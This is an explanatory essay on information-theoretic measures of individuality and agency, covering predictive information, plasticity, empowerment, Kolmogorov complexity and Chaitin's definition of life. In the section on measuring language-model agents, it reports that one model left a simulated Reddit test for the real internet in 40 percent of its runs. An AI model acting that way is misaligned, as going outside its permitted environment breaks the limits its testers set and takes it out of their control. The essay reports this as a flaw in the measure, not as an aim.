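This is because the uncertainty about each parameter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. You can then tell apart $\sqrt N$ times as many values, which amounts to $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per parameter. For the coin, $K=1$ and $N=100$, so the formula gives 3.3 bits. The exact figure is lower because the formula leaves out a constant.

Bialek and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins always influence each other with the same strength. Only the last spin helps predict the next, so predictive information stays finite. In the second, the strength takes a new random value every 400,000 spins. A reader can learn the current value, so predictive information grows logarithmically. In the third, distant spins influence each other too, so there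 are ever more strengths to learn, and predictive information grows as a power law.

Predictive information is defined without choosing a model of the data, but it is still a property "of an ensemble of data", as Bialek and colleagues put it. The logarithm comes from averaging over the values the parameters might have had. For someone who knows the coin's bias, the predictive information is zero rather than 2.7 bits.

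In the formula, $K$ is the number of parameters of the process that generates the data. This may differ from the number in the model that learns from the data, so an AI model's billions of weights can't simply be used as $K$. Bialek and colleagues also warned that redundant parameters don't count, and that the formula holds only when the observations far outnumber the effective dimensions of the problem. They suspected that language belongs to the power-law class, where no finite number of parameters is enough.

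Recent measurements mostly support this suspicion. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to estimate how many bits each character of English needs given the preceding text. The estimate kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters in web pages and Wikipedia articles, but seemed to level off in poems. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, scored passages from long documents with and without an equal length of preceding text, and found that the benefit of the preceding text grows as a power of the length. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) instead finds entropy growth compatible with a power of the logarithm of the length.

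The first two studies take their probabilities from another learner, the language model that does the scoring. Lufkin and colleagues note that the gain they measure may differ from the true mutual information, and that their results describe the source of a whole corpus, not any one document.

These results matter for $A^*$ because anything that predicts a text as well as possible must carry at least the predictive information in its state. If that information grows without limit, no fixed amount of memory is enough for optimal prediction. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, it soon came close to its final performance at short distances but learned to use distant text much more slowly. How far back a model's effective memory reaches therefore depends on the stage of training.

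### Which runs to count

Someone measuring an AI system can choose among several ensembles. To compare them, suppose a company runs an assistant that, after each message from its customer, sets a note to that message's language. The system's state is the assistant's weights and the note, and the environment's state is the latest message. Each customer writes in only one of eight languages. Assume also that half of all training runs produce a polite assistant and half a blunt one, with no other differences.

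| Ensemble | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation with one customer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed weights, test conversations spread evenly over eight languages | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies in service, 90% of customers writing in English | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| One assistant serving those customers in turn, with a one-in-ten chance of a new one at each message | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Models retrained with new random seeds, one French customer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

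In the second and third rows, $A^*$ measures how much an assistant carries forward about its particular conversation. The assistants are identical, but their scores differ because the tester chose an even mix of languages and the customers' mix was uneven. $A$ measures what the note adds beyond the latest message, which is zero when every message reveals its language. If half the messages in the test contained only numbers, and the assistant kept its old note after those, $A$ would be 1.5 bits.

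The fourth row describes an agent with persistent memory over its whole deployment. $A^*$ now measures how well today's note predicts the next one, and $nC$ measures customer turnover. This is the only multi-customer ensemble in the table that you could estimate by watching one agent, assuming the mix of customers stays stable.

In the last row, the members of the ensemble differ only in their weights. $A^*$ measures how much the training runs differ from one another. $A$ is just as high, because the customer's message doesn't reveal whether the assistant is polite.

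The habit of noting the language comes entirely from the weights, and an assistant without it would score zero in the first four rows. But the weights contribute no bits to those rows because they are the same in every member of the ensemble, so $H(W)=0$, as for the frozen unit in a known state. They affect the score only through the mechanism, by determining what happens to the note.

To assign Shannon information to a model's weights, you have to specify which other weights the model might have had. One choice is the set of weights that retraining with different seeds could produce. If a training program takes a 32-bit seed and is otherwise deterministic, it can produce at most $2^{32}$ different models, so the weights carry at most 32 bits across this ensemble, even if the file holds billions of numbers. Varying the training data as well would raise the limit, but the finished model doesn't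 determine how much variation to allow.

A tester can restore an AI assistant to its starting point, run it a thousand times and count the outcomes, which a biologist can't do with an ant colony. The results are observed frequencies, and anyone with the same weights and test conversations can check them. But the five rows are five correct answers about one product, so the tester still has to choose a question. A company that wants to know how much its assistant retains about actual customers should count across the copies in service, while a researcher studying how much the outcome of training depends on chance should count across repeated training runs.

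Restoring an agent also limits what you can measure. If every run starts from the same snapshot, the present state is certain, so $A^*$ for the first step is zero, as it was for the bacteria after an experimenter turned on all their switches. You need many different snapshots, but an agent deployed once has only those from its own past.

### Plasticity

Some researchers have proposed measuring the learner's openness to its environment directly. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations $O$ to its actions $A_i$. In its simplest form, for an agent that acts first at each step, the flow over $n$ steps is

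$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_1,\dots,O_{i-1};\,A_i\mid A_1,\dots,A_{i-1})$$

Each term is the amount by which all the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, given the earlier actions. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity. The full definition allows any two stretches of time and takes the largest value over a chosen set of environments, so adding environments can never lower the plasticity.

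Empowerment is the capacity of an agent's actions to affect what it senses. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, which is the same quantity with the roles of agent and environment reversed. They also prove that, over the same stretch of time, an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than roughly the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller.

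Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. In the last room the lever controls the light completely. The mouse can receive the most information in the first room and has the most control in the last. In the rooms between, more control comes with less information.

One consequence, surprising for a measure of learning, is that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. A robot that at first wanders through a fixed maze and later runs straight to the exit has clearly learned something, but its earlier moves determined everything it saw, so someone who knows the moves learns nothing more from the observations. Abel and colleagues accept this because an environment that could not have gone otherwise gives the agent nothing to respond to. They suggest that a variant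 based on the agent's internal state would avoid this result, because an agent that forgets some of its past may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable.

That variant is easy to calculate for the coin counter. At every toss, 1 bit flows from the tosses into the counter's state if the coin is fair, and none if it is two-headed. If the environment set contains every possible coin, the maximum is at the fair coin, whose next toss is hardest to predict. So this measure favours environments that supply a lot of information, whether or not the agent can use it.

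In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) derived an equation for the behaviour that maximizes a step-by-step version of plasticity, and solved it in three small simulated worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, the resulting agent had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Empowerment was zero because the agent's action there is a fixed function of its state, so the action adds nothing to a prediction of the next state.

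The third world has two rooms joined by a bridge, one where every action moves the agent to a random square and one where the agent goes where it chooses. The agent crossed to the random room. Lucas and Precup present this work as preliminary, towards agents that balance plasticity, empowerment and reward. Taken alone, the result shows that high plasticity can come from surroundings with nothing to learn.

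### Measurements on artificial agents

Researchers have applied related measures to larger agents, and each study had to decide which runs to count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much a language-model agent's action reveals about a randomly chosen later state, given the present state. This measure, called effective empowerment, uses the actions the agent actually takes, whereas ordinary empowerment searches for the best distribution of actions.

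Counting doesn't work for text because the same situation can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues instead trained a network to turn each description into a short list of numbers and estimated the information from those lists. The estimates agreed well with directly calculated values in a grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

They then removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, which reduced an agent's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Letting the agent see its last three responses instead of none raised its empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. On simulated websites, empowerment tracked the agents' success in three of four domains.

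These measures can give higher scores for variety that doesn't help with the task. One model did badly on a simulated copy of Reddit but scored high because, in 40 percent of its runs, it left the test site for the real internet and visited many different irrelevant pages. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages.

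Part of the score also comes from how the testers set the goals. Song and colleagues gave the agent a random goal in each run of the grid world but left the goals out of the calculation. An agent told to reach the right-hand corner steps right and is later on the right, so the step predicts the later position partly because the goal influences both. If every run had the same goal, and the agent always made the same move from the same square, the score would be zero however well the agent steered.

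Pigozzi and Levin (2026) apply the second repair in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained agents on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pendulum to a simplified version of Minecraft, with two training methods, two network designs and ten random seeds for each combination. At intervals they froze the weights and ran ten test episodes. From each episode they estimated causal emergence, the information that a network's internal activity as a whole provides about its future beyond what its parts provide separately.

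Their total of 50,400 episodes implies 21 weight freezes per run, but they also report freezing the weights every 5,000 steps of million-step runs, which would give about 200. Anyone repeating the study should check the interval.

In all six tasks, causal emergence in the first fifth of training predicted an agent's final reward better than any single standard measure of network activity. The standard measures combined predicted it better than causal emergence in four tasks, and adding causal emergence to them improved the prediction in three. However, each value describes one frozen network over one episode, so the learning between those points appears only as a change from one value to the next.

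Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, measure single agents in operation. They took 21 agents trained to control a simulated running robot, froze them, and computed a ratio in a window that slides along each agent's record:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;\,S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

In this formula, $S$ is what the agent observes, $A$ is its action and $S'$ is the observation that follows. The ratio can't exceed one half. The ratio averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and Hafez and colleagues treat values near one third as a signature of agency. They also disturbed the agents in 168 trials. An alarm based on $P$ and three related quantities detected 89.3 percent of the disturbances, while one based on reward detected 44.0 percent.

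The monitoring result is useful in itself, although an alarm with four signals has more chances to go off than an alarm with one. The claim about agency is weaker. If no observation or action recurs in a window of $N$ steps, the mutual information and every entropy in the formula equal $\log_2 N$, so $P$ is exactly one third whatever the agent does. The windows didn't quite reach this extreme, because observation and action together had 0.56 more entropy than the outcome. But any record comes closer to it as a researcher divides a robot's readings more finely, so a value near one third is little evidence of agency until someone has also tried coarser divisions and a robot that moves at random.

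## Measuring information without probabilities

The same formulas produced five different sets of scores for one AI assistant, because a tester could place it in five different ensembles. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed algorithmic information, which measures a single object without placing it in an ensemble. In principle, a biologist with one record of one colony would then not need to ask what else the colony might have done.

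### The shortest program

Write the object's description as a string of bits, $x$, and choose a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can imitate every other computer. The algorithmic information in $x$, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$:

$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of bits in the program $p$. Each program must show where it ends, so that the computer can read it bit by bit and stop in the right place.

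Suppose $x$ is a million bits long and alternates between 1 and 0. A program can output $x$ by printing "10" 500,000 times, which takes about 20 bits for the number plus a small fixed amount for the instruction. Now suppose instead that $x$ records a million tosses of a fair coin. Fewer than $2^L$ programs are shorter than $L$ bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand million-bit strings has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. The shortest program for the tosses is therefore almost certainly not much shorter than a list of them.

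The conditional complexity $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when the computer also receives $y$. If $y$ is a copy of $x$, it is a few bits, however long the string. Algorithmic mutual information is the length you save by computing two strings together:

$$K(x:y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y)$$

Two copies of the same million tosses share about a million bits, and two separate runs of tosses share almost none. As in Shannon's theory, the information is symmetric, but only approximately:

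$$K(x,y)=K(x)+K(y\mid x)+O(\log n)$$

The last term is an error that grows no faster than the logarithm of the strings' combined length $n$. Knowing $x$ therefore shortens the program for $y$ by about as much as knowing $y$ shortens the program for $x$. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin reduced the error to a constant by giving the computer the shortest program for $x$ instead of $x$ itself.

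For one concrete system, the natural counterpart of organismal individuality, $A^*$, is the algorithmic mutual information $K(s_n:s_{n+1})$, where $s_n$ and $s_{n+1}$ are the system's actual states at two successive steps. If an object's state is a million incompressible bits and never changes, $A^*$ is zero for anyone who knows the state, but $K(s_n:s_{n+1})$ is about a million bits. Dividing by $K(s_{n+1})$ gives about 1, whereas the Shannon ratio is 0/0. If the unchanging state is instead a million zeros, $K(s_n:s_{n+1})$ is only about 20 bits, so the undivided quantity depends on how much detail persists as well as how reliably it persists.

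None of this would be worth much if the result depended heavily on the choice of computer. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. To run a program written for another computer $C$, the universal computer $U$ needs only a fixed prefix $\pi_C$ that tells it how to imitate $C$. Therefore, for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x)\le K_C(x)+|\pi_C|$$

If $C$ is universal too, the same holds in the other direction with another constant. Changing the programming language then shifts $K$ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

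### Entropy as average program length

Shannon's entropy and Kolmogorov's complexity agree on average. For any computable distribution $P$,

$$0\;\le\;\sum_x P(x)K(x)-H(P)\;\le\;K(P)+c$$

where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities and $c$ is a constant. The left side holds because shortest programs form a code, and no code beats the entropy on average. The right side holds because one way to specify $x$ is to describe $P$ and then give the code word for $x$ in the code that suits $P$ best.

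A million-step record of the unit that flips with probability 0.001 at each step has an entropy of about 11,400 bits. Because the distribution takes few bits to describe, a typical record also has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 11,400 bits. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for the single record you have, unlike entropy, which depends on all the records the unit might have produced.

The term $K(P)$ also explains why the two theories disagree about a single object in a known state $x$. The distribution that gives $x$ probability 1 has zero entropy, but a program for the distribution must specify the whole state, so $K(P)$ is about as large as $K(x)$. Shannon's formula leaves out this information because it takes the distribution as given.

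### Chaitin's definition of a living thing

Chaitin began using program length to define life in 1969, after reading John von Neumann's book on self-reproducing machines. He published the first version in Spanish and then, in 1970, in English. His *Toward a Mathematical Definition of “Life”* (1979) developed it further. The idea is that a living thing is a unity, so describing it whole takes a shorter program than describing its parts separately.

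To measure this, cut the object $X$ into pieces no larger than some size $d$ and write a separate program for each, without references from one piece to another. Add up the lengths, and choose the cut that gives the smallest total:

$$K_d(X)=\min\sum_i K(X_i)$$

The organization of $X$ at scale $d$ is the saving $K_d(X)-K(X)$. Chaitin proposed studying how this saving grows as the permitted pieces get smaller.

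An invented organism has 1,000 cells. Each cell holds the same genome of a million incompressible bits, plus its own 10,000 bits of random detail, such as the positions of molecules. One program for the whole organism lists the genome once and then the details, which takes $1+1{,}000\times0.01=11$ million bits. Two programs for the two halves take 6 million bits each, and 1,000 programs for the separate cells take 1,010 million bits in total. The table compares the organism with a gas and a crystal that also take 1,010 million bits to write out in full. It leaves out the fixed overhead of each extra program.

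| Object | Saving over two halves | Saving over 1,000 cell-sized pieces | Saving over 10,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas (all bits random) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Crystal (all bits the same) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Organism | 1 | 999 | 999 |

The savings are in millions of bits. Describing the pieces of a gas together saves only the few bits that each program needs to state its piece's length, because the pieces have nothing in common. The pieces of a crystal share the same pattern, but each is so simple that repeating its description takes very few bits. The organism's saving jumps when the pieces shrink to single cells, because every separate program must then contain the genome. The saving doesn't rise again when the pieces shrink to tenths of cells, because nothing repeats inside a cell. A real body would have more jumps, since tissues and organs also repeat patterns, and Chaitin expected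 one at each level of the hierarchy.

Chaitin also suggested that the mutual information between two cells measures the genetic information in one of them, because their irrelevant details are uncorrelated and cancel out. In the invented organism, describing two cells takes 2.02 million bits separately and 1.02 million together. The difference of one million bits is exactly the information in the genome.

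In *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory* (2003), Chaitin said he still had no definition of a living being, but he offered a way to divide the world into entities. Two things are algorithmically independent if $K(x,y)\approx K(x)+K(y)$. Describing your cat and your spouse separately takes little more information than describing them together, so they count as separate entities. A description of your right hand and everything it has done would be hardly simpler than a description of you and your life, so the hand counts as part of you.

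This test wrongly treats exact copies as one entity. Two copies of the same newspaper in different cities, for example, count as one because they have nearly all their content in common. Doubrovinski's theory uses an intervention on one copy to tell them apart.

### Organization and randomness

Cosgrove (2024), in *Order, Organization, and Randomness*, argues that Chaitin's definition fails because program length doesn't distinguish organization from randomness. An organism and a gas both need long descriptions. Cosgrove follows Kant in defining an organism as a thing whose parts serve one another, as the hand and the heart do, and program length doesn't measure this. Cosgrove also cites a 1997 comparison by Schmitt and Herzel in which real DNA sequences were closer to random sequences than to written text.

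If the invented organism's genome were replaced with a million coin tosses, copied into every cell, every number in the organism's row would stay the same, although the new "genome" would code for nothing. Similarly, the branches of a snowflake are complicated and nearly alike, so they share a lot of information, but nobody thinks a snowflake is organized like a body.

A second objection is weaker. Cosgrove says that Chaitin's saving amounts to the string's randomness deficiency, the difference between its full length and the length of its shortest program. A string of identical bits has the largest deficiency, so on this account the crystal should have the largest saving. The saving does nearly equal the deficiency for pieces of a few bits each, but at the scale of cells the crystal's deficiency is about 1,010 million bits and its saving is 0.02 million. The curve at larger scales allows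 Chaitin to exclude crystals. Cosgrove is right, though, that Chaitin seems to use two criteria, a jump at each level of the hierarchy and a fast overall rise, without explaining how they fit together.

Chaitin's statement that the saving is a mutual information follows from the definition, because for two pieces the saving is $K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y)$. Cosgrove also can't make sense of this statement.

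According to Cosgrove, Chaitin conceded that the proposed definition also covers the by-products of living things. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin (2007) called the whole series of papers on theoretical biology unsuccessful.

A better defence is that the theory offers other quantities besides program length. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly how long a near-shortest program takes to run. Programs that list coin tosses or print a crystal finish quickly. The shortest program for a genome may have to simulate billions of years of evolution, which would make the genome deep. Moshe Koppel proposed sophistication, which counts only the part of a shortest description that states an object's regularities and leaves out its random detail. Cosgrove's argument therefore holds for program length but not for every algorithmic measure. Someone would still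 have to show that a real genome is deep or sophisticated, and comparing thermodynamic quantities can't show this. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, points out that a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body, although the body is more complex.

The criticism is weaker against a theory of individuals than against a definition of life, because Krakauer and colleagues don't require an individual to be alive, and a snowflake is plausibly one thing. The copied newspaper is the harder case for them, because two things can share content without being one individual.

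### Choosing the language and the description

The invariance theorem guarantees a constant but doesn't limit its size. In *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003), Chaitin uses a real computer language, a version of LISP, to show that 432 extra bits are enough to join two programs into one that produces both outputs. Constants of this size don't matter for a genome, but they make $K$ useless for the state of a two-state unit, which takes one bit to write down.

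Chaitin's total also includes the constant once for every piece. If a change of language adds 432 bits to every program, the total for 1,000 cells rises by 0.4 million bits, which is negligible beside the saving of 999 million. If the pieces are only 1,000 bits long, there are about a million of them, and the total rises by 436 million bits. So the part of Chaitin's curve for the smallest pieces depends heavily on the language.

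A suitable choice of language can make any single string as simple as one likes. Suppose a computer outputs the complete description of one particular ant colony when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise ignores the first bit and behaves like $U$. This computer is universal, and the colony has a complexity of 1 bit on it. The theorem still holds, because the prefix that $U$ needs to imitate this computer has to contain the colony's description. Nobody would choose such a language in good faith, which is a good enough reason to set the problem aside for long strings and ordinary languages.

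Chaitin answers critics of this dependence on the choice of computer by saying that the constants become negligible for infinite objects, and that running time depends on the computer even more than program length does. The first point does not help with colonies, which are finite. Chaitin adds that if the universe turned out to be a giant computer, we could use that computer as $U$. This would settle the choice on physical grounds, but biologists cannot use it now.

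The observer also chooses which string describes the object, and $K$ depends on that choice. Chaitin first thought of defining randomness by program length in 1962, in a school entrance exam that asked what you would conclude from finding a pin on the moon. He recalls that the answer concerned "a digital description of an object, not about the object itself". Recording each molecule's position ten times more finely adds about 3.3 bits per coordinate, nearly all of them random, so $K$ grows without limit as the measurements improve.

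Rewriting the same facts in another format changes $K$ by only a constant, but it can change a measure that compares $K$ with the length of the string. William Dembski, Winston Ewart and Robert Marks, who support intelligent design, compared $K$ with string length to detect what they call specified complexity. In one example, they stored the 43 characters of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" at 32 bits each, or 1,376 bits in total, and compressed them to about 205 bits. Cosgrove points out that 43 random letters in the same format compress just as well, because most of the 1,376 bits are leading zeros. The saving of over 1,100 bits therefore measures the inefficiency of the format.

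### The probabilities inside program length

Program length also has a probability distribution built into it. Feed the universal computer a program whose bits you choose by tossing a fair coin. The probability that it outputs $x$ is

$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

which researchers call the universal prior. The shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$. The other programs for $x$ add at most a constant factor, so

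$$K(x)=-\log_2 m(x)+O(1)$$

Chaitin concludes that algorithmic information theory, at least in how its formulas look, is "sort of just a version of probability theory". Kolmogorov complexity is the surprise of $x$ for someone who believes that a random program produced the world. It replaces the ensemble of colonies with an ensemble of programs.

For every computable distribution $Q$, the universal prior gives $x$ a probability of at least $2^{-K(Q)-c}\,Q(x)$, for some constant $c$. Encoding data with the universal prior therefore takes at most about $K(Q)$ more bits than encoding them with $Q$ when $Q$ is known to be right. This is a strong reason to use the universal prior if you know nothing about where your data come from. But a biologist knows that colonies come from other colonies, and for short records the extra $K(Q)$ bits can be more than the record contains.

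### Why nobody can calculate K

No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, another program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program would need only the code for calculating $K$, a few lines for the search and about 30 bits for the number. If it were shorter than a billion bits, it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it were longer, a larger number would give the contradiction, since each tenfold increase adds only a few bits to the program.

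Proof is limited in the same way. If a mathematical theory proves only true statements, and its axioms and rules fit into a program of $N$ bits, it can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than $N$ plus some constant. You can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but the theory can't prove that any string beyond a certain length is complex, although nearly all long strings are.

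Measures of individuality based on $K$ are harder to estimate than $K$ itself. A short program gives an upper bound on $K$, but mutual information subtracts one complexity from the sum of two others, and the difference between upper bounds is not a bound in either direction. Suppose a machine records a million random bits from its surroundings and stores them encrypted with a 128-bit key. Its memory and surroundings share nearly a million bits, because the key is all you need to get from one to the other. Anyone who tries to compress the two together without knowing the key will conclude that they share nothing.

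Chaitin accepts the practical consequence and calls the theory "useless for practical applications, but fascinating from a philosophical point of view".

### Compressors as probability models

To get actual values, researchers replace $K(x)$ with $C(x)$, the length of $x$ after a real program has compressed it. Many of these programs are based on the Lempel–Ziv method. One version cuts the string into phrases, each the shortest that hasn't occurred before, and replaces each phrase with a reference to an earlier phrase plus one new bit. It cuts the million alternating bits into about 2,000 phrases and uses over 20,000 bits to encode them, while the number of repetitions can be written in roughly 20 bits. For stationary ergodic processes, the compressed length per step converges to the entropy rate along almost every record. This convergence result therefore requires the same two assumptions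 as counting frequencies.

To compare two objects, researchers use the normalized compression distance:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Here $xy$ is one string followed by the other. The distance is near 0 for strings that are nearly the same and near 1 for strings with nothing in common. Dividing by the longer compressed length matters when genomes differ in length. The related bacteria *Haemophilus influenzae* and *Escherichia coli* have about 1.86 and 4.77 million base pairs, and without the division this difference can make *H. influenzae* look closer to an unrelated species with a short genome.

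Minimum description length is a rule for choosing among models. For each model $M$ on a list, add the bits needed to specify the model to the bits needed to specify the data with its help, and choose the smallest total:

$$L(M)+L(x\mid M)$$

All these methods use codes in which each code word shows where it ends. The lengths $L(x)$ of such a code satisfy $\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}\le1$, so you can read $2^{-L(x)}$ as the probability the code assigns to $x$. Conversely, any probability model yields a code whose lengths are within a bit or two of $-\log_2 P(x)$. A compressor shortens strings that are probable under its implied model and must lengthen others. The language models that Scheibner and colleagues used to measure the entropy of English are compressors in this sense.

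Three simple codes for a 100-step record of a two-state unit illustrate how much the choice of code matters. The first code lists every state. The second gives the number of steps on which the unit was on, then specifies which of the records with that number is the right one. The third gives the first state and the number of flips, then specifies where the flips occurred. The table shows the lengths in bits.

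| Record | Every state | Count of "on" | Count of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| On throughout | 100 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Off for 50 steps, then on for 50 | 100 | 103.0 | 14.3 |
| Alternating at every step | 100 | 103.0 | 7.6 |

The first code corresponds to a fair-coin model. The second assigns each record the same probability as an observer who considers every bias equally likely, the observer from the coin counter's table. The third does the same for an observer who considers every flip rate equally likely.

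Each code gives an estimate of the information that the first 50 steps share with the last 50, which is $C(x)+C(y)-C(xy)$. For the record that is on throughout, the estimates are 0, 4.7 and 5.6 bits. For the record that changes halfway, the second code gives −91.7 bits, because it compresses each half to a few bits but encodes the whole in slightly more bits than the uncompressed record. Exact algorithmic mutual information can't fall far below zero, so a large negative value means that the code doesn't fit the record.

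The minimum description length rule would select the third code for the record that changes halfway. Identifying one of the three codes takes 1.6 bits, which amounts to giving each a prior probability of one third, and brings the total to 15.9 bits. A fourth code, for records that change exactly once, would shorten the record to 7.6 bits, or 9.6 including the 2 bits needed to identify the code. But a researcher who adds that code after seeing the record could just as easily add one that shortens this record to a single bit.

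## Finding individuals in a single run

Program length measures the information in one object without an ensemble, but Chaitin's test for entities counted two copies of a newspaper as one thing. Doubrovinski separates the copies by changing the first and seeing what happens to the second. The theory applies to simulated worlds with a fixed rule, one run at a time. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions and proved the theorems under Doubrovinski's direction.

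### Causes of single objects

Using algorithmic information to find causes goes back to Janzing and Schölkopf's *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008). If two texts share a lot of algorithmic information, then one influenced the other or something else influenced both. Shannon's theory can't justify this conclusion from a single pair of texts.

The algorithmic Markov condition extends the idea to any number of objects. Let $pa_j^*$ be the shortest program for the direct causes of an object $x_j$, and let $nd_j$ be all the other objects that $x_j$ did not influence. Then

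$$I(x_j:nd_j\mid pa_j^*)\approx 0$$

Once you know an object's direct causes, you learn nothing more about it from the things it had no effect on. Suppose one monk copies manuscript B from A, and another copies C from B. If C contains a long passage that is in A but missing from B, the second monk must have had another source. Janzing and Schölkopf prove this rule for any objects that short programs compute from their causes and independent extra inputs.

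A long match between two strings is not enough to establish a causal link. Two people who write down the same 1,000 binary digits may both have chosen the digits of π, which a short program can generate, so the strings share little information. By contrast, the genomes of two strangers share a lot of information because both are human, so evidence that they are related must come from similarities beyond those all human genomes share. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that causality is relative to background information. Since no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for every string, *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) replaces it with a computable upper bound.

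We can use the condition to correctly trace two copies of a newspaper to a common source, but not to determine when perturbing one copy would change the other.

### Sites, lineages and perturbations

In a cellular automaton, each cell of a grid has a few possible states, and a fixed rule updates all the cells at once from the states of nearby cells. Doubrovinski's grids are infinite, and a run starts from a finite pattern on an empty background. Because the rule is deterministic, the starting pattern determines the whole run. You intervene by stopping the run, changing the states of some cells, and letting the rule continue.

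A site is a finite set of cells, its window, at one time. Two sites at successive times form a step if every cell in the later window depends on a cell in the earlier one, and every cell in the earlier window influences a cell in the later one. If the windows contain $v$ and $v'$, the cost of the step is

$$\max\{K(v'\mid v,\theta),\;K(v\mid v',\theta)\}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the rule and the two times. This is the information that entered the window or the information that left it, whichever is larger. A pattern that slides one cell to the right costs a few bits per step, however complicated it is.

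A lineage at threshold $k$ is a sequence of sites, one for each time, that meets two conditions. Continuity requires each step to take at most $k$ bits. Integrity requires that any change you make to a site's contents can be recovered from every later site. A lineage's contents may therefore change completely, as long as they change gradually and carry earlier changes forward.

Transmission makes "recover" precise. Replace the contents of the source window with a perturbation $\delta$, let the run continue, and write $v^\delta$ for what then appears in the target window. Let $z$ consist of the rule, the source site, the target time and the actual states of all cells outside the source window at the moment you intervene. The source transmits to the target at level $k$ if a program of at most $k$ bits can find the target window from $z$, and if

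$$K(\delta\mid z,v^\delta)\le k\quad\text{for at least 3/4 of all possible }\delta$$

The source is separated from the target at level $k$ if, again for at least 3/4 of all $\delta$, the target has almost no information about the perturbation:

$$I(\delta:v^\delta\mid z)\le k$$

Transmission and separation cannot both hold once the source window contains more than about $2k$ bits. Each condition can fail for at most a quarter of the perturbations, so if both held, at least half of the perturbations would satisfy both. More than half of all perturbations are incompressible to within one bit, so at least one of these would be recoverable from a target that contains almost nothing about it, which is a contradiction. The fraction 3/4 is a convention, since any fraction above one half would support the same argument with slightly larger constants.

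Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if one transmits to the other at that time or later, or if a chain of such links connects them. Fission is the splitting of one individual, and fusion is the merging of two.

Doubrovinski illustrates fission with the ship of Theseus. Carpenters replace its planks one at a time, and someone builds a second ship from the old planks. There is one individual before the split and two after it, and Doubrovinski sees no further fact about which ship is the original. But integrity requires more than this example suggests, because a scratch on an old plank leaves with the plank, and the repaired ship keeps it only if the carpenters copy it onto the new one. Without such copying, the repaired ship stops being a continuation of the original once it has lost more than $k$ bits of such detail.

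Doubrovinski doesn't fix the shape of a descendant in advance. A descendant window must meet four conditions:

- A short program can find it from $z$. Otherwise you could assemble a descendant from scattered cells wherever the information happened to be.
- It reveals most perturbations of the source.
- It is connected, so you can't divide it into two parts that have no effect on each other in one step. Otherwise half of one copy and half of another would count as a descendant.
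- It is close to the smallest size that meets the other conditions. Otherwise any huge region around a descendant would count as well.

A window is autonomous if some later connected window receives its perturbations in full but receives at most $k$ bits from perturbations of the ring of cells around it. Doubrovinski describes this as an interventional counterpart of a Markov blanket.

### What a run leaves out

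Two exact copies determine each other completely, so comparing their contents can't show that they are two things. Doubrovinski proves that even the whole run can't determine whether they are one individual or two. Suppose each cell holds two bits. The first bits contain two copies of a pattern $q$ cells long, some distance apart, and the second bits are all 0. One rule never changes anything, while another keeps the first bits in place and moves the second bits one cell to the right at each step. Since the second bits are all 0, both rules produce the same run. Now replace the contents of the left copy, which takes $2q$ bits. None of those bits reach the right copy under the first rule, but $q$ of them do under the second. For thresholds between roughly $q$ and $2q$, the copies are therefore two individuals under the first rule and one under the second.

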